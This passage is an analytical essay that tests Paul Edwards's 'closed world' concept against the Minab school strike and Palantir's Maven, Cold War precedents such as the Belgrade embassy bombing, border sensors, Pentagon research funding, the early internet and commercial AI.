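Baker's theory, based on these cases, is that a bureaucracy needs people who notice when its rules do not fit a situation, but cannot admit this without making the rules look optional. He thinks much of this noticing happened in the meetings and reports that Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, regards as waste. If software removes those meetings and reports, he argues, the bureaucracy will follow its rules exactly, even when they are wrong.

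Baker bases this argument on the historian Theodore Porter's study of why institutions prefer numbers to judgement, Harry Braverman's work on how managers take control of labour, and Suchman's 1987 book about plans. He cites *The Closed World* only for the history of Igloo White. His essay is therefore evidence about targeting, but not about Edwards's influence as a theorist.

Baker also thinks the pattern is older than digital computers, and follows the historian Michael Sherry in tracing it to the early doctrine of precision bombing. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde give a similar history, in which air power enthusiasts in the 1920s hoped to defeat an enemy by systematically bombing its industry, and the US Air Force tied the same ideas to computers in the 1960s and 1970s. This history is compatible with Edwards's argument, which does not depend on computers having started the ambition. But finding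 the ambition in a modern targeting system is not enough to show that the system inherited it from the Cold War.

### What did the language models do?

Much of the public argument after the strike was about whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, had picked the school. Baker considers this a distraction. He writes that Palantir added language models to its software only in late 2024, to summarise documents and answer queries, and that older kinds of software find the targets and combine the sensor data. Lindsay also doubts that AI caused this mistake, but he concedes that Maven and Claude may have helped make the rush to a thousand targets possible. *US Airstrike on Iran School Caused by Outdated Intel & AI Errors* (2026), published in the Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi, reported in September that the causes included both outdated intelligence and faults in the fast AI-assisted targeting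 system.

These accounts conflict over Maven, but less over language models, because "AI-assisted targeting" could refer to any of the software. A language model could also contribute without choosing a target, for instance by summarising a file but omitting the date it was last checked. Nobody has shown that this happened. Amnesty holds that the military failed to take all feasible precautions whether or not it used AI.

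### Two readings of the strike

One can read Minab as a closed world in Edwards's sense. The target package looked complete and matched the database, and everyone who handled it worked from it, so a fact that was obvious from the street could not reach them. On this reading, the old database entry triggered the disaster, but the cause was a system in which people worked with a representation of the building instead of the building itself.

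Lindsay gives a more ordinary explanation, that the military probably made the mistake "the old-fashioned way". He suggests that an analyst with hundreds of old targets to review finds it easier to leave an entry alone than to push to change it, so the error passes one routine review after another, and then a war starts and everyone is in a hurry. Lindsay says he is speculating about the details.

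He does have a precedent from the Kosovo war of 1999, in which he served as an intelligence officer. The United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which the Central Intelligence Agency had mistaken for a Yugoslav arms agency. As Baker retells the story from Lindsay's earlier book, analysts had the agency's street address but no coordinates, so they estimated its location from three outdated maps and chose a building 440 metres away from it. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved to that building, but the military's database did not include the move. Several agencies then validated the target, each relying on the one before, so the error appeared to have been checked many times. The bombs landed where the planners had aimed them and killed three Chinese journalists.

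The Belgrade case shows that this kind of mistake can happen without AI. It still fits the closed-world reading, because a slide that several agencies approve without anyone checking the street is a fair example of what Edwards meant. But the same could be said of almost any misidentified building. The concept can explain Minab only if investigators could find evidence that would count against it.

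The most useful evidence would be the review history of the database entry. If nobody had opened it since 2013, the military neglected its records, and a bigger staff or a better schedule might have saved the school. If analysts had looked at recent pictures showing the playground and still confirmed the old label, the ordinary reading would be much harder to defend. It would also help to know whether anyone expressed doubts, and how those doubts were handled. On the night of the embassy bombing, an analyst telephoned headquarters, but he was asked about collateral damage and could not put his worry in those terms, so the strike went ahead. A similar call about Minab would suggest that the procedure did not allow for the right question.

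Investigators could also check whether Maven's screen showed operators how old the entry was, and whether operators had a practical way to send a target back. If the screen showed the date and they had time to act on it, Maven itself would look less like the problem. Investigators could also compare error rates for targets that went through Maven with those for similar targets processed without it at a similar pace.

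The closest thing to such a comparison is an investigation of Maven's early use in Somalia. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The monitoring group Airwars published its own version of the investigation as *Maven's dawn* (2026). The rise in deaths could have had other causes, such as more strikes or looser rules, so it does not show that the software caused additional deaths. But it counts against Work's hypothesis that AI would reduce civilian deaths.

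### Judgement and numbers of staff

In an earlier article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb argue that machine learning makes prediction easier. This raises the value of what prediction depends on, which is good data and human judgement about which predictions matter and why. Both are often scarce in war, where enemies hide and deceive and people disagree about the aim. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that people will become more important in armed forces that rely more on AI.

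Scarlet Dragon went in the opposite direction, from about 2,000 people to twenty. Nothing was lost only if the other 1,980 did nothing but move data between systems. Lindsay's experience in Anbar suggests that many of them may have been doing roughly that, or making things worse. Fyfe's account of British officers suggests that some were catching mistakes. An army that wants to keep the people who catch mistakes and cut the rest has to know who they are, and Baker argues that organisations are bad at knowing this.

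This argument counts against the dream of automated control, but it doesn't depend on Edwards's concept. It is also compatible with useful AI, such as software that compares old target entries with current maps and flags mismatches. Lindsay has continued to cite Edwards's book. Lindsay (2023), an article on military AI, lists it in a footnote beside other works on technology and the American military, which shows little more than that he knows the book.

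### Edwards returns to the book

Edwards addressed the question himself in a talk at the Politecnico di Torino on 7 May 2026 (Politecnico di Torino 2026). According to the abstract, the attempt to build AI into weapons in the 1980s "fizzled" but set directions for systems now in use. The abstract leaves open whether the book's argument applies to military AI today, and it mentions successes as well as failures. Edwards gives more weight here to shrinking decision times, which he links to weapons becoming faster and stealthier. He also notes that private companies now market AI tools to the United States, NATO and other forces, a change from the military-funded research described in his book.

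His reading list for the talk includes Baker's article, Lindsay's essay on Minab, and Goldfarb and Lindsay's article, so his audience could compare conflicting explanations. The issues he names include data quality and human judgement, the two things that failed at Minab by almost every account. He also asks whether the next ten years will strengthen or end American military dominance of the globe.

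## Does the concept carry over to surveillance, AI research and civilian AI?

In 1970 the US Border Patrol installed ground sensors along the border with Mexico and linked them to computers by radio. Iván Chaar López, who teaches American studies at the University of Texas at Austin, tells the history of this "electronic fence" and of later border drones in *The Cybernetic Border* (2024). *New Code for the Same Old Dreams* (Macknight, 2025), a profile of Chaar López, reports that the technology came from the sensor barrier that Robert McNamara ordered in Vietnam, which included Igloo White. The border sensors turned footsteps into seismic readings and body heat into infrared signals. They often raised false alarms or missed crossings, but officials stayed enthusiastic about them.

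The Border Patrol was catching many more people by then, after the Bracero Program, which had brought in Mexican farm workers on temporary contracts, had ended and Congress had rewritten immigration law in 1965. Chaar-López writes in *Sensing Intruders* (2019) that federal officials spoke of an "invisible invasion" and drew on cybernetics for the concepts they needed to organise enforcement. His earlier conference paper, *Cybernetics, Technology, and Nation-Making in the U.S. Borderlands* (2016), describes cybernetics as a drive to treat the physical world and social life as "information systems open for capture".

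This sounds much like a closed world, but the likeness does not show that Chaar López got the idea from Edwards. He summarises his own book in *Borders Are War by Other Means*, published in Public Books. There he takes from the philosopher Michel Foucault the idea that politics continues war by quieter means, and he does not mention Edwards. Edwards also drew heavily on Foucault, and two scholars who read the same philosopher and study related sensors could reach similar conclusions independently.

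The concept fits part of what happened at the border. As with SAGE, the promise of automatic control outlived the equipment's failures. But Edwards's closed world is a space under siege, whereas a border has to let people through. In *Border Media, Near and Far*, a review of the book, DiBella (2025) compares the American border to a cell membrane that takes in labour and expels bodies. The enemy also differs, since Edwards's planners were fighting communism, while Chaar López argues that the fence's designers built racial bias into it by aiming it at Mexican migrants.

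Immigration databases are closer to Edwards's idea than the fence is. Palantir's ImmigrationOS combines records from several government databases and is supposed to show officials, in nearly real time, which migrants have left the country on their own. Chaar López points out that such systems extend the border far beyond the boundary line. They can cover someone in Chicago who has a file, whereas the fence misses someone who walks past a broken sensor in the desert.

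According to Macknight, Chaar López thinks today's AI border systems are, metaphorically, running code written half a century ago. His example is Lattice, the defence company Anduril's sensor network, which alerts border agents when it detects people. The evidence for this continuity is uneven. Equipment did pass from Vietnam to the 1970 fence, but the link from the fence to Lattice is mostly a resemblance, and Chaar López says he is "less concerned about neat continuations of cause and effect". He also thinks people in power care little whether the systems work. But officials might keep buying unreliable sensors because they cost less than extra patrols, and ruling that out would require data on detection rates and costs.

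DiBella complains that "cybernetics" in the book felt more like a framing metaphor than a coherent subject. "Closed world" could also become more of a metaphor than a coherent concept if it has to cover both a buried sensor and an immigration database.

### Pentagon research grants

Edwards's account of mutual orientation follows a few people, such as Jay Forrester and George Valley, through one project. Widder, Gururaja and Suchman looked for a similar relationship in thousands of documents in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024). They started with 46,175 calls for research proposals that American agencies had issued between late 2007 and late 2023. They then kept only the Defense Department's calls, which left 9,292, and only PDF files, which left 7,187.

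The researchers used software to decide what to read, starting with a search engine that found keywords. A clustering program grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, which revealed the programmes that the Pentagon repeats every year or so. A topic model sorted passages into 40 themes according to which words tend to occur together. The researchers then closely read three recurring basic-research programmes and a selection from 101 search results for "AI" among DARPA's calls. They searched 7,187 documents but describe their analysis as indicative, so readers can infer little from that total about how common any of the findings is.

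Widder and colleagues find that the Pentagon steers "basic" research towards war. A 2024 fellowship invited "blue sky" work with no application in mind, but required it to relate to long-term national security needs. An Army programme for historically Black colleges suggested artillery targeting as a use for laser sensing. They argue that the word "basic" lets researchers avoid moral questions about how their work will be used.

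They also noticed what they call the "one small problem" caveat, in which officials praise a method, name a flaw that stops it from working in realistic conditions, and offer money to fix the flaw. In 2011, for example, officials complained that game theory described "emotionless geniuses" rather than average people. At first, officials did not give deep learning, the technique behind most current AI, even this qualified praise. A 2018 funding call described its "crippling fragility", and several calls barred researchers from using it. By 2020 officials were citing the success of self-driving cars as evidence for machine learning, while admitting that tiny disturbances could make it fail. Self-driving cars were then still in limited trials, though driverless taxis have since entered regular service in American cities.

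Suchman had made a similar complaint about the AI commission. But any research funder has to name an unsolved problem to justify a grant. The caveat would be better evidence of something peculiar to the military if it appeared less often in civilian calls. Researchers could check this using the nearly 37,000 calls from other agencies in the original download.

The DARPA calls come closest to Edwards's subject. In 2010 the agency wanted a camera for unmanned ground vehicles that could recognise actions, such as a vehicle approaching a checkpoint, and predict what would happen next. In DARPA's example, a boy carrying an object walks towards a soldier, and the camera should predict that he will hand it over. Widder and colleagues note that in Israeli operations in the occupied Palestinian territories, the soldier might shoot the boy instead. By 2022 DARPA wanted a human analyst to help the machine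 learn, and a framework that could hold a web of knowledge on a "global scale". An encyclopaedia of everything that might matter to an analyst is a fair modern version of the toy-block microworlds, but it covers the whole planet.

Widder and colleagues describe the two-way relationship between the Pentagon and AI researchers as "mutual enlistment". The idea is nearly the same as mutual orientation, but they credit it to the sociologist Michel Callon, whose term "enrolment" covers the ways people recruit others to a shared definition of a problem. They cite Edwards once, in a footnote, for the history of how psychologists came to describe people as machines that could serve as parts of a command system. They also write, without crediting Edwards, that a 2019 DARPA project on "open-world novelty" stays within an "arguably closed-world" psychology, though the phrase could equally echo the technical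 sense used in logic. A citation count would miss these parallels and give the footnote the same weight as Suchman's whole article on the closed world.

Their best evidence that researchers influence the Pentagon is that the calls follow academic fashion. Control theory was prominent in the late 2000s, network science took over around 2012, and AI was the most prominent by the end. During revisions of one 2013 call in the social sciences, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", the name of an algorithm.

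There is less evidence for influence in the other direction. A funding call shows what officials wanted, but not what researchers proposed or what they did with the money. Edwards, by contrast, could follow Whirlwind from a flight simulator to an air-defence computer. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that studying the contracts the Pentagon awarded would deepen their work.

Defense funding is also spread very unevenly. Carnegie Mellon University gets 42 percent of its research funding from the Defense Department, which is enough to shape what a department works on. But the Pentagon no longer dominates the field as it did in the ARPA era. Mutual orientation may therefore describe some laboratories well, but not the AI industry.

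### The history without the concept

Writers on AI can use the history in *The Closed World* without its central idea, and sometimes without the book. *Death by Data* (Fitzgerald 2025) discusses SAGE, Igloo White and AI targeting in Gaza, but does not list Edwards in its references and takes its account of Igloo White from a later book on drones. Kevin Baker's essay on Maven draws on Edwards, but only for this history. Of these writers, only Suchman uses the central idea.

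Fitzgerald has a theoretical reason to look beyond Edwards's concept. He is a Marxist who studies how companies turn more and more of life into data they can use. In his view, the old relationship between business and the armed forces has partly reversed. Governments have long bought weapons in the belief that military spending would stimulate industry, and still do, but the data industry's practices are now also reshaping the military.

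One of his examples is the adoption by American intelligence agencies of internal wikis and social media, where analysts could tag people. An analyst who tags somebody as a security risk is making a judgement, but if the system then reports how many analysts have confirmed the tag, the judgement starts to look like a measurement, and its origin is hard to see. Jon Lindsay saw something very similar happen to names on PowerPoint slides in Anbar, but the agencies' tools were modelled on the consumer internet. Edwards's argument doesn't rule out this kind of borrowing from civilian technology, though he was writing about a period when most of the money and many of the techniques came from military projects.

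### The internet as a test

The historian Roy Rosenzweig raised the main difficulty for civilian uses of the concept in his 1998 review essay *Wizards, Bureaucrats, Warriors & Hackers*. Edwards evidently takes the essay seriously, because it is the only work about his book on the reading list that the Politecnico di Torino published for his 2026 talk. Rosenzweig calls the book "sometimes brilliant" and accepts much of it. He thinks its readers will find it hard to see the military's part in the internet as accidental or benign.

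Edwards claimed that digital computers displaced analogue ones, which represent numbers by continuous quantities such as voltages, partly because digital machines suited the vision of central control. Rosenzweig complains that Edwards never makes clear how computing would have differed without defence money, and asks whether people would have analogue computers on their desks or no computers at all.

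Some evidence supports Edwards. Rosenzweig himself cites the historian Larry Owens, who found that digital computing won at MIT partly because of Cold War worries about disorder. Edwards could also point to the memory and telephone links that came out of SAGE. However, Forrester had chosen a digital design before air defence was a consideration. The Air Force's money sped up particular inventions but did not decide what kind of computer everyone would use. It would therefore be rash to assume that a modern chatbot inherited a bias towards central control from 1950s hardware.

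Rosenzweig also thinks Edwards neglected people who resisted the closed world. His main case is the ARPANET, the Pentagon-funded network from which the internet grew. One of its sources was a 1964 proposal by Paul Baran, an engineer at the Cold War think tank RAND. Baran wanted communications that would survive a nuclear attack, so he designed a network with no centre for an enemy to destroy. Fear of nuclear attack had also produced SAGE's control rooms. Some defence officials were suspicious of the ARPANET at first because subordinates could use it to send messages without their commanders' approval.

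The politics around the ARPANET were also mixed. In December 1968, fifty senior professors at MIT signed a statement that the government's actions in Vietnam had shaken their confidence in its judgement. The following April, 8,000 students and faculty at Stanford voted to commend protesters who had targeted the Stanford Research Institute over its military work. Six months later, the institute was one end of the network's first successful connection. Severo Ornstein, an engineer who helped build the network, wore an anti-war button to a Pentagon briefing and later chaired Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility.

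The Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, intended the network for sharing expensive computers, but users turned to email. Within a year of the first program for sending messages across the network, email made up three-quarters of the traffic. At MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, which received ARPA funding, the programmer Richard Stallman campaigned against passwords until the Defense Department threatened to disconnect the lab's computer. Rosenzweig concludes that the internet came from both the closed world of the Cold War and an "open world" of protest and counterculture.

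He is careful not to portray the network's builders as radicals. During MIT's one-day strike in March 1969, most students and faculty went to their labs and classes as usual. Most of the graduate students who worked on the network were willing to take Pentagon money, and early online groups mainly discussed technical problems, followed by hobbies such as science fiction and chess.

Edwards did discuss some opposition, including Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility and remnants of the green world in some Green parties, feminist witchcraft and deep ecology, though he placed these remnants at the far margins of society. He could also answer that the early ARPANET was literally a closed world, because only selected sites could join, and that the Pentagon would not have paid for it without expecting a military benefit. Rosenzweig agrees with both points. In 1983 the Defense Department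 moved its own communications to a separate closed network, and civilians continued to open up theirs.

None of these replies shows that a technology keeps its first sponsor's politics in every later use. Students came to use a network paid for by the Pentagon to talk about chess. Software that companies developed for civilian customers can also end up in military use, as it did in Maven.

### Commercial AI

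Rosenzweig thought business posed the deeper threat to an open internet. In the 1970s Bill Gates wrote an angry letter to hobbyists who were copying his software without paying. IBM and the Digital Equipment Corporation sold private networks meant to tie customers to their machines. Those networks failed partly because the Defense Department had adopted and released TCP/IP, an open standard that anyone could use.

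Rosenzweig calls corporate capitalism an alternative closed system, but he uses "closed" to mean that a company owns something and restricts who can use or copy it. Edwards meant that a centre tries to watch and direct everything within a boundary. Either can happen without the other, since a software company can lock in its customers without trying to watch or direct what they do, and an army can run its command system on open standards.

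A commercial chatbot shares some features of Edwards's closed world. Its company usually runs the model on central computers, can keep records of conversations, and can change the model's behaviour for everyone at once. But there is no siege, and the company does not need its users to serve a common struggle. They use the same model to write code, plan holidays and argue about philosophy. Central control over a product is also much weaker than the total oversight that SAGE's builders promised.

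Private funding alone does not determine whether the concept carries over to civilian AI. Rosenzweig notes that when early computer companies began to pay for their own research, they knew the military was a guaranteed customer. Today's large AI companies have an enormous civilian market, so they depend much less on the military than Forrester's group depended on the Air Force. The Pentagon can still buy their models and pay for changes to them, but it has less power to decide what kind of technology they build in the first place.

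The missing struggle can come from elsewhere, especially from talk of an AI race with China. In 2019 DARPA asked for technologies that would give American forces "increased lethality in an era of eroding dominance". Widder and colleagues respond that in 2023 the United States spent more on defence than the next ten countries combined. Palantir's Alex Karp has said that AI weapons have reached their "Oppenheimer moment", a claim that also helps sell Palantir's products. A company that mostly sells AI tools for email and spreadsheets has less reason to describe its product that way, unless it wants military contracts or the government's support against a foreign rival.
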